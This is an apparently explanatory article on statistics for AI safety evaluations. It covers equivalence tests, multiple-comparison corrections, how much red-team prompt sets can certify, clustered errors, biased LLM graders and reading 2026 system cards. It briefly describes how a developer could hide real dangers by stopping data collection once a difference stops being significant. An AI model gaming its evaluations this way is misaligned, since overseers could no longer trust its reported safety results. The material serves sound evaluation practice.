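Three of the four domains in the study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights didn't meet the rule for material uplift, but that doesn't show that the model is harmless in them. A non-significant result can mean that the model gives no meaningful help, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect its help. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner call confusing the two one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature.

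A non-significant result is even less reassuring after a correction. With twenty one-sided tests, a gain of 2.7 standard errors would not pass Bonferroni's threshold, yet its 90% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 4.3 standard errors, entirely above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend following a non-significant result with an equivalence test, so that a claim of safety is based on evidence that the effect is small.

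### Testing whether uplift is below a margin

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the largest effect that would not matter. Suppose it is 1 point on a ten-point scale.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true effect is +1 point or more.
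3. Test the null hypothesis that the true effect is −1 point or less.
4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

For ordinary symmetric intervals, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

A safety evaluator usually cares only whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, since making them worse is no reason to delay a release. The evaluator can then skip step 3 and test only whether uplift is below the margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The model passes if its average gain plus 1.645 standard errors is less than 1 point. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tests at the stricter 0.025 level, which means that the upper end of the 95% interval must be below the margin.

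The next table gives four possible results for scores with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| People per group | Average gain | 90% interval | Significant uplift | Uplift shown to be below 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.1 | No | No |
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The average gain is 0.2 points in both non-significant studies, but only the larger one is evidence of safety. In the study with 400 people per group, the model does help, but by less than the margin.

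If the model gives no uplift, a study needs about 69 people per group for a 90% chance of passing this test. Halving the margin to half a point would require about four times as many.

### Justifying the margin

The test is only as convincing as its margin. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, requires companies to justify a margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and states that no single rule fits every situation. AI developers have even less guidance, and OpenAI's 2024 study left open how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect, but that would be a generous margin, because a model that tripled people's success rate could pass.

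*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises basing the margin on a practical limit, such as an energy budget, instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a preregistered margin of 2 percentage points and explains that its paired comparisons could not show anything smaller. That limitation doesn't explain why a two-point difference wouldn't matter.

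A margin chosen after the results are known is weaker still. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, the researchers added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion, after seeing the main outcomes. All five comparisons passed, but the researchers label the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. In the study with 100 people per group and a gain of 0.2 points, that margin is about 0.67 points, the upper end of the 90% interval. This can reassure a reader who considers a gain of 1 point dangerous, but a reader who worries about half a point can see that the study doesn't settle the question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026),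 which tests what models can report about their own computation, takes this approach. It has more than 11,000 paired trials, so an effect could be statistically significant even if it were far too small to matter.

Critics object that a margin taken from the data always passes its own test. If someone repeated the study, the new result would meet the 0.67-point margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is still useful for decisions. If harm increases with uplift, a 95% upper bound on uplift gives a 95% upper bound on harm. This guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the confidence level in advance, rather than trying several and picking a convenient one. A developer with a release rule still has to decide how large a bound to accept.

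### Blocking on any alarm or requiring every pass

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model based on its results on twenty tasks. If the developer blocks the release whenever any task shows significant uplift at the 5% level, it will block 64% of harmless models when the tests are independent. The opposite rule is to release the model only if, on every task, a test shows that uplift is below the margin.

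Under this all-pass rule, each test can use the full 5% without a correction. If the model is dangerous on at least one task, say task 7, its uplift on that task is at or above the margin. The developer can release the model only if all twenty tests pass, so the test for task 7 would have to pass wrongly. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the chance of releasing a dangerous model is also at most 5%, for any number of tasks and any correlation between them.

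Roger Berger described this kind of test, the intersection-union test, in 1982. The name comes from its two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is a union (the model is dangerous on task 1, or task 2, or any other), and the claim of safety is an intersection (it is safe on task 1, and task 2, and all the others). *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applied the idea to generic drugs, which must match the original. The two-sided equivalence test is also an example, because both of its one-sided tests must pass, so each can use the full 5%.

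The actual error rate is often far below 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a paper on planning studies with several outcomes, points out that two independent tests would both pass wrongly only 0.25% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions raising the threshold for each test as a way to recover some power. That would be a mistake in a safety evaluation, because a model may well be dangerous on one task and clearly safe on the other nineteen. With a threshold of 0.10, such a model could pass nearly 10% of the time.

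The argument covers only the single claim that the model is safe on every task. If the developer lists the tasks that passed and calls each of them safe, any dangerous task could be listed by mistake, so the tests need a correction. *PRISM* made five separate claims of equivalence, so it divided the 5% significance level by five and used 98% intervals. A single claim about all five comparisons together would have needed only 90% intervals.

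#### The cost in power

A safe model has to pass all twenty tests. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, it does so only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the test results have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 48%. With 69 people per group, a model with a slight but acceptable uplift of half the margin would pass each test only about 43% of the time, and would almost never pass all twenty.

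Spotify has the same problem when it decides whether to release a change to its app. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule with two main requirements. At least one success measure must improve significantly, and tests must show that no "guardrail" measure has fallen by more than a set margin. The success measures split the 5% between them because any one of them is enough, while each guardrail test uses the full 5% because all of them must pass.

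Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that a harmless change would pass ten independent guardrail tests, each with 80% power, less than 11% of the time. They propose dividing the acceptable chance of missing a safe change among the tests, as Bonferroni's correction divides alpha. For 80% power overall across twenty tests, a safe model may fail each test at most 1% of the time (0.20/20), so each test needs 99% power. In the example with a one-point margin, that takes about 127 people per group instead of 69.

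#### Passing on average

Pooling the tasks makes the test easier to pass, but a pass then shows only that the model is safe on average, not on every task. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models' scores on four safety benchmarks with and without three kinds of scaffold, using about 60,000 responses and a preregistered margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. Two of the scaffolds passed on average. Each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant after Holm's correction but well within the margin.

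When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only four of the twelve comparisons passed. One of the scaffolds that passed on average uses a second copy of the model to criticise the first copy's answer. This raised scores by 4.1 points on a test of truthfulness and 2.1 on a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user. Its effect on a test of refusals was within the margin. Since the average fell by 0.8 points, the score on the remaining benchmark, a test of social bias, must have dropped by roughly seven to nine points.

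Two of this scaffold's failures were therefore improvements, which a one-sided test would probably have passed. An average can hide a drop like the one on the bias test, but an all-pass rule would catch it.

### Retesting the flagged tasks

A developer can also keep the any-alarm rule but confirm each alarm before acting on it. The developer tests all twenty tasks at 5%, retests only the flagged tasks at 5% on new data, and blocks the release if any task is significant again.

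A harmless task has a 0.25% chance of two false alarms in a row (0.05 × 0.05). Over twenty independent tasks, the chance of any confirmed false alarm is 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 4.9%, almost the same as with Bonferroni's correction. With 80% power at each stage, the chance of confirming a real effect is 64% (0.8 × 0.8). With the first stage's data alone, a one-sided test with Bonferroni's correction would detect the same effect 37% of the time.

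When the model is harmless, there is little to retest, because the first stage flags only one task in twenty on average. The developer can therefore use a larger sample for the retest. Doubling the number of people in the second stage raises the overall power to about 78%. Overall power can't exceed the first stage's 80%, because the developer doesn't retest tasks that the first stage missed.

The new data must be independent of the old. Running a model again on the same questions doesn't help if the task was first flagged because those questions happened to suit the model. The developer should also plan the retest to detect the smallest uplift that matters, rather than the gain seen in the first stage, because tasks flagged by chance tend to have exaggerated gains.

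The next table compares the rules for twenty independent tasks. The harmless model gives no uplift on any task, and the dangerous model gives uplift equal to the margin on one task and none on the others.

| Rule | People per group | Harmless model released | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any alarm, 5% per task | 69 | 36% | 4% |
| Block on any alarm, with Bonferroni | 69 | 95% | 43% |
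| Block on any alarm, with Bonferroni | 127 | 95% | 12% |
| Block only if a retest confirms an alarm | 69, plus 69 for each retest | 95% | 18% |
| Release only if every test passes | 69 | 12% | 0.7% |
| Release only if every test passes | 127 | 82% | 4% |

With 69 people per group, a developer would release far fewer dangerous models by retesting than by using Bonferroni's correction, and just as many harmless ones. But only the all-pass rule guarantees a limit on the chance of releasing a dangerous model. Under the other rules, that chance depends on statistical power, so a developer would release more dangerous models with a smaller study.

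### When no harmful output appears

Many safety tests have no comparison group. For example, an evaluator sends a model a few hundred harmful requests, finds no harmful output, and wants to know how high the true rate of harmful output could still be.

If the model produces harmful output at a rate of p, the chance that n independent prompts all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

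1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 prompts with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Suppose the evaluator does this for twenty categories of request, with 300 prompts each, and publishes a bound for every category. Each bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. For a 95% chance that all twenty bounds hold, the evaluator lowers the error rate allowed for each one from 0.05 to 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The bound for a category with no failures then doubles to about 2.0%. Bringing it back to 1.0% would take about 600 prompts per category.

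The all-pass rule avoids this wider bound. Suppose the developer commits in advance to a single claim, that every category has a rate below 1%, and makes it only if all twenty categories are clean. Then 299 prompts per category are enough, because a category with a rate of 1% or more would come out clean at most 5% of the time.

But even a model with a harmful output rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the allowed rate, would pass this rule only about 0.2% of the time, because it would have to produce no harmful output in 6,000 prompts. If the developer instead uses 1,000 prompts per category, it can accept up to four harmful outputs in each and still keep the error rate below 5%. The same model would then pass all twenty categories about 93% of the time.

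### How much red-team test sets can certify

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight published test sets, ranging from 250 prompts in XSTest to 2,100 in a subset of SafetyBench. Most of the sets are collections of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Kaur calculated the probability of false certification, the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful output would produce none during the test.

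| True rate of harmful output | 250 prompts (XSTest) | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (SafetyBench) | Prompts needed to keep it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For any rate below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a failure wouldn't double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate.

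Comparing two models' rates of harmful output takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If a new model halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, tests on the eight sets have between 15% and 59% power to detect the improvement. A test with 80% power would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures describe sample sizes at assumed rates, not the quality of the test sets. The sets also measure different things. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

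Kaur treats each set as a single category, and dividing a set into several categories makes the bounds much weaker. If 520 clean prompts were split equally among twenty categories, each category would have 26, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% for the whole set to 11% for each category. For all twenty bounds to hold at once, each would have to be 21%.

Similar prompts weaken the evidence too. Test sets often contain many variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts were in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

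A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two of the sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. No one knows whether they resemble real attacks, because there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team's full campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would shift the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much between a harmful rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To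 estimate the 90%, the evaluator has to run the same campaign against models known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

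## Checking the p-values and reading a published report

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that each p-value is valid. If the original p-values are too small, the adjusted ones will be as well, sometimes by so much that the correction gives almost no protection against false positives.

### Related answers counted as independent

Suppose an evaluator writes ten harmful requests and rewords each of them ten ways. The model refuses every version of six requests and answers every version of the other four, so it refuses 60% of the 100 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the standard error would be 4.9 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%. But the model treated every version of a request the same way, so the evaluator learned no more than ten prompts would have shown. The standard error for ten prompts is 15.5 points, which gives an interval from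 about 30% to 90%.

A clustered standard error allows for this. Evan Miller recommended it for AI evaluations in 2024, and Mandujano Reyes restates the formula, which can be written as:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

n is the number of prompts, sᵢ is the score on prompt i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different prompts in the same group, counted in both orders. If the model tends to pass or fail a whole group together, most of these products are positive and the variance grows. In the example, the ordinary variance is 0.0024 and the sum is 216, which adds 0.0216 to the variance. The total is 0.024, and its square root is 0.155, the same 15.5 points.

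In simulations with 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions each, Mandujano Reyes found that clustered standard errors averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary ones, depending on how closely related the questions were. Miller had reported ratios of up to three on real reading and mathematics tests. The next table shows how understating standard errors by such factors affects twenty independent two-sided tests when there are no real effects.

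| Correct standard error divided by the one used | False positives per test at 0.05 | At least one false positive in twenty tests, after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 47% |
| 1.6 | 22% | 70% |
| 2.1 | 35% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | Over 99% |

The Bonferroni correction requires a result of about three standard errors. If the reported standard errors are half their correct size, chance regularly produces results that large.

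The problem is often smaller when two models answer the same questions. If a group of questions is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel if one model is much better on some groups and worse on others, which could easily happen if new safeguards block one kind of request completely.

Repeated runs of the same question need the same treatment, because they provide little information about other questions. The simplest fix is to average the runs for each question and analyse the averages.

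Ignoring the structure of the data can also make p-values too large. Mandujano Reyes tested whether the six small models differed on MMLU-Pro. The p-value was 0.0005 when the analysis matched their answers question by question, and 0.013 when it ignored the matching.

### Normal approximations with small counts

Many standard significance tests assume that an average score is normally distributed. This assumption works well for large samples, but safety evaluations often have few prompts per category and very few failures.

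Suppose an old model gives no harmful answers to 20 prompts and a new one gives four. A common normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.025. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, gives 0.106. Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too large, but even a less conservative version gives 0.053.

The approximation gets worse as p-values get smaller, and corrections for multiple comparisons depend on small p-values. If the new model gives eight harmful answers instead of four, the approximation produces a p-value of 0.00026, about a thirteenth of the exact test's 0.0033. Bonferroni's threshold for twenty tests is 0.0025, so the result is significant only if the approximation is used.

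*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* criticises existing advice on AI evaluation for relying on such approximations, which are unrealistic for the small test sets that many people now write for themselves. Its evalstats package reports no statistics for test sets with fewer than 15 items.

### Stopping when the result is significant

An evaluator who can easily add data may check the results after each batch and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With two equal batches, this raises the false positive rate to about 8%, as in Pawitan and Sjölander's example. The rate rises to 14% with five batches, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty.

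A Bonferroni correction for the number of tasks doesn't account for these extra looks. If an evaluator checks each of twenty tasks up to ten times against the threshold of 0.0025, more than a fifth of studies with no real effects will have at least one false positive.

The evaluator can avoid this problem and still look early by planning the looks and using a stricter threshold at each one. For a single test with data arriving in equal batches, the p-value at each look must be below about 0.016 for five batches or about 0.011 for ten. A reader can't tell from the final p-value how many looks there were, so the report has to give the stopping rule.

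A developer could also misuse the opposite rule by adding prompts whenever a new model looks significantly worse and stopping once the difference is no longer significant. That would hide some real dangers, and the published table would look like an ordinary null result.

### The same grader on every task

Evaluators often use an AI model to grade answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* lists several known biases of these graders, including a preference for longer answers, more confident answers and answers they wrote themselves. If a new model writes longer answers than the old one, the grader may give the new model higher scores on all twenty tasks.

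More data makes this kind of error worse. Suppose the two models are equally good, but the grader's bias gives the new one an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations on every task. A one-sided test with Bonferroni's correction for twenty tasks would give a significant result on a given task about 8% of the time with 100 answers per model, and 95% of the time with 1,000. Nearly every task would then show an improvement, and a reader might take their agreement as confirmation. Pooling the tasks wouldn't help, because the bias has the same direction on all of them.

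*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that close agreement with people, which researchers often cite to defend an automated grader, is not enough to justify relying on it. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the paper reports that the risk of false positives is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a precise grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model produces a significant difference.

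The paper recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people grade a random sample of each model's answers, and the evaluator uses their scores to estimate and remove the automated grader's average error. Suppose the grader gives the old model an average of 7.0 and the new one 7.4. In the samples, people's scores match the grader's on average for the old model but are 0.3 points lower than the grader's for the new one. The corrected averages are 7.0 and 7.1, so most of the apparent improvement disappears. The standard error must also include the uncertainty from the human-graded samples, which can be large if people grade only a few dozen answers.

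By the paper's rule of thumb, the squared correlation between the automated and human scores should be at least 0.4 for the grader to be worth using, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use.

### Why significant effects are exaggerated

Even when every p-value is valid, significant effects tend to look larger than they are. With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's 2024 study, a one-sided t-test requires an observed difference of at least 0.47 standard deviations for significance at the 0.05 level, and about 0.92 at the 0.001 level. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, any significant result overestimates it.

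The next table uses the normal approximation to show how large the overestimate is on average.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Power at 0.05 | Average significant estimate | Power at 0.001 | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 28% | 0.64 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.80 | 27% | 1.05 |

A stricter threshold makes false positives rarer, but the estimates that pass it are more exaggerated. At a threshold of 0.001, the average significant estimate is close to one standard deviation whether the true effect is 0, 0.3 or 0.7, so a reader can infer very little about the true effect from the size of a significant estimate.

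Choosing the task with the largest estimate also exaggerates the effect, even without a significance test. If the true effect is 0.3 on each of twenty independent tasks, the largest of the twenty estimates will average 0.83.

Reassuring results can be exaggerated too. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on 500 prompts each and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers. If all five have a true rate of 2%, the best one will show a rate of about 1.3% on average. The developer should report the released version's rate on new prompts.

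Testing again on new data removes the exaggeration, as long as the evaluator reports the new estimate whatever it is. But the new study must be large enough to detect the true effect. An evaluator who believed an estimate of 0.64 would recruit about 31 people per group for 80% power. If the true effect were 0.3, that study would have only 32% power and would probably fail to detect the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 138 people per group.

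### How to check a report

A reader can check most published evaluations in six steps:

1. Count the tests, including every measure, subgroup, model and testing condition in the appendices.
2. Find the family by asking which of these tests support the decision or claim in question.
3. Look for a plan that the evaluators wrote before they saw the data, and compare it with what they reported.
4. Recompute Holm's correction from the p-values of the tests in the family.
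5. Look at the size of each effect and its confidence interval.
6. For each null result, ask how large an effect the data still allow.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on twelve categories of harmful request, with 300 independent prompts in each. The report says the new model is significantly worse in three categories, with p-values of 0.0022, 0.02 and 0.04, and not significantly different in the other nine. The developer will delay the release if the new model is worse in any category.

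All twelve tests inform that decision, so they form one family. If the developer had named one of the three categories in advance as its main concern, the reader could use that category's p-value without correction. Otherwise, Holm's correction multiplies the three p-values by 12, 11 and 10, giving 0.026, 0.22 and 0.40, so only the first is still significant.

The reader needs only the number of tests for this calculation, not the other nine p-values. If the report doesn't give that number, the reader can divide 0.05 by the smallest p-value to find the largest number of tests at which the result would remain significant. A p-value of 0.0022 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 22 tests.

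If a report gives a confidence interval but no p-value, the reader can calculate the p-value from the interval. For a difference of 6 points with a 95% interval from 1 to 11, the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92, or 2.55 points. The difference is 2.35 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.019. For a ratio, the calculation uses the logarithms of the ratio and the interval's limits. Many papers don't report intervals either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

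In the category that passed Holm's correction, the old model gave 3 harmful answers and the new one gave 17, so the harmful rate rose from 1.0% to 5.7%. A method suited to small counts gives a 95% interval for the increase of about 1.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Since the reader picked this category because it stood out, the true increase is probably below the measured 4.7 points.

In one of the nine categories with no significant difference, the old model gave two harmful answers and the new one gave three. The confidence interval for the change in the harmful rate runs from a decrease of 1.5 percentage points to an increase of 2.3, so the rate could have risen from 0.7% to 3.0%. If the developer considers a one-point increase dangerous, this result doesn't show that the new model is safe. The result would also fail an equivalence test with a one-point margin, because the 90% interval extends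 to an increase of about 1.9 points.

The second and third steps depend most on what the evaluators disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guidance document, asks them to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. Without a stated purpose, two careful readers could choose different families of tests and disagree about which results are significant.

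### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more detailed standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria and covers automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several of the criteria help with the steps above:

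| What STREAM asks for | How it helps a reader |
|---|---|
| The number of questions | Shows whether normal approximations are reasonable |
| A measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs | Allows the reader to recompute a p-value |
| Scores that would show a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators set them beforehand | Shows whether there was a prior plan |
| Results under other testing conditions, or a statement that there were none | Reveals some of the other comparisons |
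| Any check of the automated grader against people or another grader | May reveal errors that affect every task |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered them in advance | Shows which tests informed the decision |

None of the 28 criteria covers how many comparisons the evaluators made or whether they corrected for them. A report could meet the standard with twenty 95% intervals and no warning that at least one probably misses the true value. Readers would still have the numbers they need to make the correction themselves.

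A report can meet the criterion about automated graders by giving a measure of agreement, such as a correlation. In the standard's example, experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their scores correlate at about 0.8 with the grader's. That meets the evalstats rule of thumb, but a correlation doesn't change if the grader adds half a point to every answer from one model. A reader would also need the average difference between human and automated scores for each model.

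McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and highest scores to be the most informative in most cases, because even one dangerous answer can matter. But the highest score rises with the number of runs. In their example, a model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 60% and the best of a hundred about 68%. Two models' highest scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators ran both models the same number of times.

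The standard's example of a plan registered in advance also has a multiple comparisons problem. The developer raises the model's risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. If the conditions were independent and each had a 5% chance of being met by accident, the model would meet three or more by accident only 0.12% of the time, so the overall rule is strict. But one condition is that the model beats the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, and the chance of meeting it by accident rises with the number of benchmarks. Suppose the model's true score is one standard error below the experts' average on every benchmark. It would meet the condition by chance 2.5% of the time with two independent benchmarks, 18% with five and 49% with ten. The plan should therefore fix the total number of benchmarks as well as the number the model has to beat.

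#### How three developers' reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. The developers had published all three before the standard existed.

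All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores, which the other two developers gave. None of the developers stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion, so readers couldn't check whether the conclusions followed a rule set in advance.

One of Anthropic's tests had only 33 questions. On a test of that size, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 points on either side, even if the questions are independent. If someone compares two models that score near 50% as if they had answered separate sets of questions, the scores must differ by about 24 points to be significant, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

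The o3 report also shows why readers should check which version of a test produced a null result. OpenAI found no difference between o3 and an earlier model, o1, on the virology test, where both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers later used their harder version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been unable to detect further improvement. An interval around the zero difference wouldn't have revealed this, because it describes only the version OpenAI used.

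STREAM doesn't yet fully cover uplift studies. For those, McCaslin and colleagues point to existing clinical trial standards and to public registries for study plans. They also advise researchers to say what a study had enough power to show, which readers need to know for the sixth step.

### Reading the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's testing and safeguards. Recent cards cover far more than chemistry and biology, so even the first step takes some work.

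OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has about 25 separately headed evaluations before the part on dangerous capabilities. They cover attempts to get round the model's safeguards, health questions, deception, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Many have several results. One part of the chapter on monitoring has six pages of findings for individual test environments.

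If OpenAI made only one comparison under each heading, and nothing had changed since the previous model, 25 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive 72% of the time. The actual number of comparisons is certainly larger. A reader who picks out the one evaluation that got worse should therefore give it little weight unless its p-value is well below 0.002, the Bonferroni threshold for 25 tests.

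The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) help with the second step. For biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI separates the evaluations it uses to assess a risk level from "additional informational assessments", a distinction similar to the one between confirmatory and exploratory tests. A reader checking the judgment that a model is below the critical level for biology can treat the evaluations listed under that level as one family and leave out the informational ones. This is justified only if OpenAI assigned the evaluations to these groups before it saw the results.

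The card covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Comparing both with an earlier model doubles the number of tests. The results would also be correlated because both comparisons use the same baseline.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Its summary makes several kinds of claim that need different checks. On the standard safety evaluations, Anthropic calls the results "mixed" compared with Claude Mythos 5. Chance alone would produce mixed results if the two models were equally safe, because about half of the scores would go up and half down. To check whether anything changed, a reader would have to list all the differences in the detailed results and see which remain significant after Holm's correction.

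The cybersecurity results are harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on "almost all" of the cyber evaluations in the card, and names four of them. When nearly every difference is large and in the same direction, a correction for multiple comparisons changes little. The main statistical worries are then problems that affect every test at once, such as giving one model more time or more attempts.

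Anthropic also says that the new models "meet or exceed" Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests. Showing that they exceed Mythos 5 requires evidence of a difference, while showing that they meet it requires evidence that they are not worse by more than a chosen margin. The comparisons with Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are separate sets of statistical tests, and a reader should count both when correcting for multiple comparisons.

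Reviews of system cards add another layer of selection. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November review of Anthropic's next card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has covered so many cards that he now focuses on what is new. This makes sense for regular readers, but anyone who looks only for scores that have changed since the last card will find some that changed by chance. Before relying on a result quoted in a review, a reader should check the full card and count the results that stayed the same.

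The sixth step matters most for the judgments that determine safeguards. In its September card, Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Low scores support the conclusion that the model could not replace these experts only if the tests could have detected that capability and the upper ends of the intervals are below the level that would cause concern.
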